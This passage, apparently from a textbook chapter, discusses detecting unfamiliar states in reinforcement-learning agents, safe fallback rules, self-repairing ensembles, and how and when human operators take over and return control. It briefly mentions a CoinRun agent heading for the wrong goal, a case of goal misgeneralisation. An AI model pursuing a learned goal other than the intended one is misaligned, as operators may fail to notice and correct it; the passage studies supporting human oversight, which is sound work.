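Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states doesn't give the agent a better action. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) studied a simulated two-legged walker controlled from camera images. When the walker's torso became three or five times heavier, its return fell to about 26, whereas milder changes such as lower friction left the return above 900. A detector distinguished the heavier walkers from the normal one almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

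Using that information to improve walking was much harder. Penalising uncertain plans didn't help. Retraining the controller on the heavier body reduced its return with the normal body by 20 to 50 points, and adding one general correction to all its actions reduced that return by 410. The most successful method left the controller unchanged and added a separately trained correction only when the detector recognised a known kind of change. This raised the return by 5 to 8 points without significantly affecting normal walking. The improvement is statistically reliable, but a walker with a return of about 33 instead of 26 still can't walk properly. A correction trained for weakened motors appeared to make performance worse.

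Part of the difficulty is that the detector detected a change but could barely distinguish one unfamiliar body from another. A person who takes over after such an alarm may be no better informed, and then $L_{\text{human}}$ is also high and the handover achieves little.

Recovery is much easier when one simple action is safe in almost any situation. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, simulated a truck crossing a road where traffic had never exceeded 15 metres per second in training. If 10 networks' value estimates for the chosen action differed too much, a backup rule stopped the truck before the crossing, provided it could still brake in time. With traffic at up to 25 metres per second, this rule cut collisions to almost zero, but more trips ran out of time. Amidar has no equivalent safe action, because the enemies keep moving when the player stands still.

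Some systems try to recover without a person. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that an expert is rarely available when the change happens. In its method, several networks combine their proposed actions into one and keep training on it. The networks recovered from faulty sensors in simulated control tasks, but only if random parts of their input had been hidden during training. The method relies on the combined action being good, so if all the networks had learned to run past the coin, training on their consensus would only strengthen the habit.

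### What the operator needs at handover

A warning must leave the operator enough time to take over. In the robot study by Jiang and colleagues, the robot was exploring effectively again about 11 seconds after a learned alert and 14 seconds after one from the fixed rule, though the difference could be due to chance. An Amidar player may be two seconds away from an enemy when the warning appears. If the operator needs four seconds to look up and find the player on the board, even an accurate warning comes too late. Any delay in the detector further reduces the time available. Researchers who study semi-automated driving therefore vary the time allowed for a takeover. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) did this with participants who were busy with another task.

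The people supervising the exploring robot mostly decided to step in when it stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already covered. A CoinRun agent heading for the wrong goal gives no such signs, so its operator needs a message that includes what has changed, what the agent is about to do and how long the operator has to act. "Unusual state" would leave the operator to work out what is wrong, whereas "The agent is about to pass the coin, and in simulation it earns nothing" makes clear what to do.

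The handover rule compares taking over now with letting the agent continue to the end, but a system can also wait for more evidence while recovery is still possible. In the Amidar example, a 50% chance of failure gives an expected loss of 10 if the agent continues to the end and 8 if the operator takes over now. If the next few seconds will reveal whether the agent is stuck, and nothing will be lost in the meantime, waiting lowers the expected loss to 4 because the operator needs to step in only half the time. But if the agent's next move could kill the player, the operator should take over at once. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes this as an optimal stopping problem, in which waiting may bring useful evidence but risks an irreversible action.

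Returning control to the agent requires the same care, because the agent may fail from wherever the person has left the player. In a demonstration by Conlon and colleagues, a box blocked a robot's path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor drove it around the box. The robot then reassessed its confidence from the new position, and the supervisor let it continue only after it reported "very good confidence". The study's first author was the supervisor in all 10 runs, so whether other operators would use the reports equally well still needs to be tested.
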